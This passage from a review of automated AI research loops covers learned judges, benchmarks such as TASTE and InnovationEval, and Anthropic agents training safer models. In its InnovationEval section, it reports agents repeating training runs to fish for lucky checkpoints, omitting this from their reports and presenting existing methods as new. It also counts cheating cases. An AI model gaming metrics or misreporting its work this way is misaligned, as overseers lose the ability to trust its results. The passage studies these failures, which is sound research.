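On International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a hand-built pipeline produced complete solutions more often than the Red Queen prover, but the Red Queen prover had the higher average score because it wrote more nearly complete proofs. One of the three graders had evolved alongside the Red Queen prover. Without that grader, the Red Queen prover averages 4.03 and the hand-built pipeline 4.08. With 20 problems, neither difference is meaningful. Iacob and colleagues think a longer search would probably overtake the hand-built pipeline,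 but they have not run one.

Two smaller experiments with a weaker model isolate the effect of replacing the grader. The evolved grader agreed with human grades on 67 percent of proofs with replacement and 56 percent without it. A simpler search, which let graders improve but never used them to guide the provers, reached 66 percent. Most of the grader's improvement may therefore come simply from searching for a better one. The provers scored 3.60 with replacement, 2.64 without it and 3.05 in the simpler search, but the margins of error overlap.

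When a score reaches its ceiling, a builder can also make the tasks harder. In another of these experiments, agents designed reward functions for training a four-legged robot to walk, and the obstacles in the robot's path grew larger as the search went on. The final test was jumping, which was never measured during the search. All five searches with obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five without them.

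The ground-truth examples used to test the evaluators set a new limit. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if these examples are weak or biased, and that even good examples confine them to distinctions the examples already contain. An evaluator tested against conference decisions can learn to predict those decisions more accurately, but the test doesn't reward it for noticing a flaw that the conference's reviewers usually miss. Iacob and colleagues hope that additional goals, such as the one for AI-written papers, will help evaluators go beyond the examples, but someone still has to think of each goal.

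### Learned judges as gates

A learned judge has a true and a false acceptance rate like any other gate, and a builder can measure both on examples that experts have labeled. *SoundnessBench* (2026) does this for research proposals. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, accepted all the proposals that experts considered sound, but also 94.6 percent of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt cut the false acceptance rate to 44 percent, but it also lowered the true acceptance rate to 74 percent.

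If a fifth of a loop's proposals are sound, then 21 percent of those accepted with the standard prompt would be sound, barely better than accepting everything. The harsher prompt would raise the share to 30 percent. Telling a judge to be strict helps, but not nearly enough for the judge to be the only check on proposals.

Newer models have trouble with a similar task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A language model generated the proposals. Four researchers scored each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and came from researchers who felt strongly confident.

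The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Random guessing would average 50 percent and would match or beat Fable 5's score about 4 percent of the time. Because Fable 5 was the best of many models tested, its score could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the leaders on general agent benchmarks, scored near chance. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang reports a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

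Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18. Those 18 pairs resemble the choice in a search loop between several proposals for solving the same problem. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on such pairs, models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question.

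The human figure also has weaknesses. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time, so a typical pair may have no reliable answer for a judge to learn. One reader of *TASTE* objected online that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes per proposal, and the models used few tokens and no web search. More effort might improve both the human and the model results.

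*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that weak judgment of this kind matters because even honest agents can produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor human reviewers notice. People would then believe they had made a system safe when they had not.

### What agents achieve when a benchmark exists

Agents do far better on safety problems that benchmarks can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic project on ten such problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing ways to train a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one GPU.

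The score for each problem combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the harness calculated what percentage of the original model's gap to a perfect score the training had closed, then took the geometric mean of these percentages. If a method closes 50 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 4 percent on a third, the geometric mean is 22 percent, while the ordinary average would be 35 percent. If a method fails to improve even a single benchmark in the set, its score is zero, regardless of its results on the others.

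This design matters because improvement on one benchmark may not carry over to others. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, an online commentary on the project, reports an example from its appendix. Agents that optimized for a single benchmark of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model reads) closed 71 percent of the gap on it, but the same method closed 2 percent on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

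With several benchmarks, the top method for each of the ten problems also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also behaved better in almost every case when another model tested them in simulated conversations.

The project compared the agents with 28 researchers who had published on these problems and had up to eight hours to write down an idea. On all seven problems for which the researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human one. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge both points.

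In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The same audit had guided the search, so 65 percent is probably too high.

### Whether checking or ideas set the limit

These results support the view, shared by Iacob and colleagues, that evaluation is the hard part of self-improvement. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) offer the broadest evidence in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. They counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields and ranked each field by how people check its work. Fifty-three of the loops were in fields where work can be checked by running tests, comparing answers, running simulations or reproducing reported results. The other two were in fields that require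 laboratory-style procedures or expert judgment.

Models also tend to be better in fields where checking is easy, so Tan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of model ability from that of easy checking. When they held ability constant, the number of loops still fell as checking became harder (a correlation of −0.67). The link with ability was weaker (0.45) and not statistically significant when they held the difficulty of checking constant. However, 17 fields are too few to show that one correlation is really stronger than the other. The count also measures where people have built loops, not how far those loops got, and people naturally build them where checking takes the least work.

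By contrast, ideas were plentiful for the problems in the Anthropic project, at least partly because other people had already published them. The agents did no better in 30 runs that began with an idea from one of the human researchers than in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But all the agents first read a survey of the published research, so both groups had human ideas to work with. On flattery, 98 percent of the methods were variations on a known technique. In a single trial without the survey, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29 to 21 percent.

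Epoch AI, a research group, tested what happens when the necessary idea is missing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each agent had a clear metric, a strong starting method and 3,000 hours of GPU time, but no internet access.

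On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and with equal training time the figure was 15 percent. This small gain seems to have come from methods the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement, with Epoch AI putting its gain at 2 percent of the human method's.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 barely mentioned this in its final report, and Sol left it out. Both agents also presented ineffective or existing methods as new in their reports. In the Anthropic project, agents had to describe each method before seeing any result, and a second model compared the description with the code. That rule would have made some of these claims harder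 to write, but it would not have stopped the repeated runs. Such runs made up 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Anthropic found among 1,601 attempts.

InnovationEval is hard to reconcile with the claim that checking is the only limit, because better checking would have exposed the false gains without producing a real one. The follow-up tests also complicate the opposite claim. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training still failed to match its result, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. Part of the shortfall was therefore in carrying out the idea. The evaluation covers only one technique, and others might be easier to rediscover.

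*IdeaTaste* (2026) points to the same gap between a direction and a workable plan. It compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with papers that researchers published the following year. The models often chose the same tasks and general methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. A good idea might not resemble any human work, so experts also reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. They rated the models' proposals lower, most of all on their chance of success, and gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper.

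Mathematics provides the strongest counterexample. Levent Alpöge guided the approach to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof checker could confirm the result but could not supply the ideas, so models can produce important new ideas in at least one field where checking is exact. Training a language model offers much weaker feedback, because each experiment takes hours and returns a noisy number that gives little indication of why a method failed. A more informative evaluation might also help the proposer find better ideas there, so a shortage of ideas can be partly a problem with the harness.
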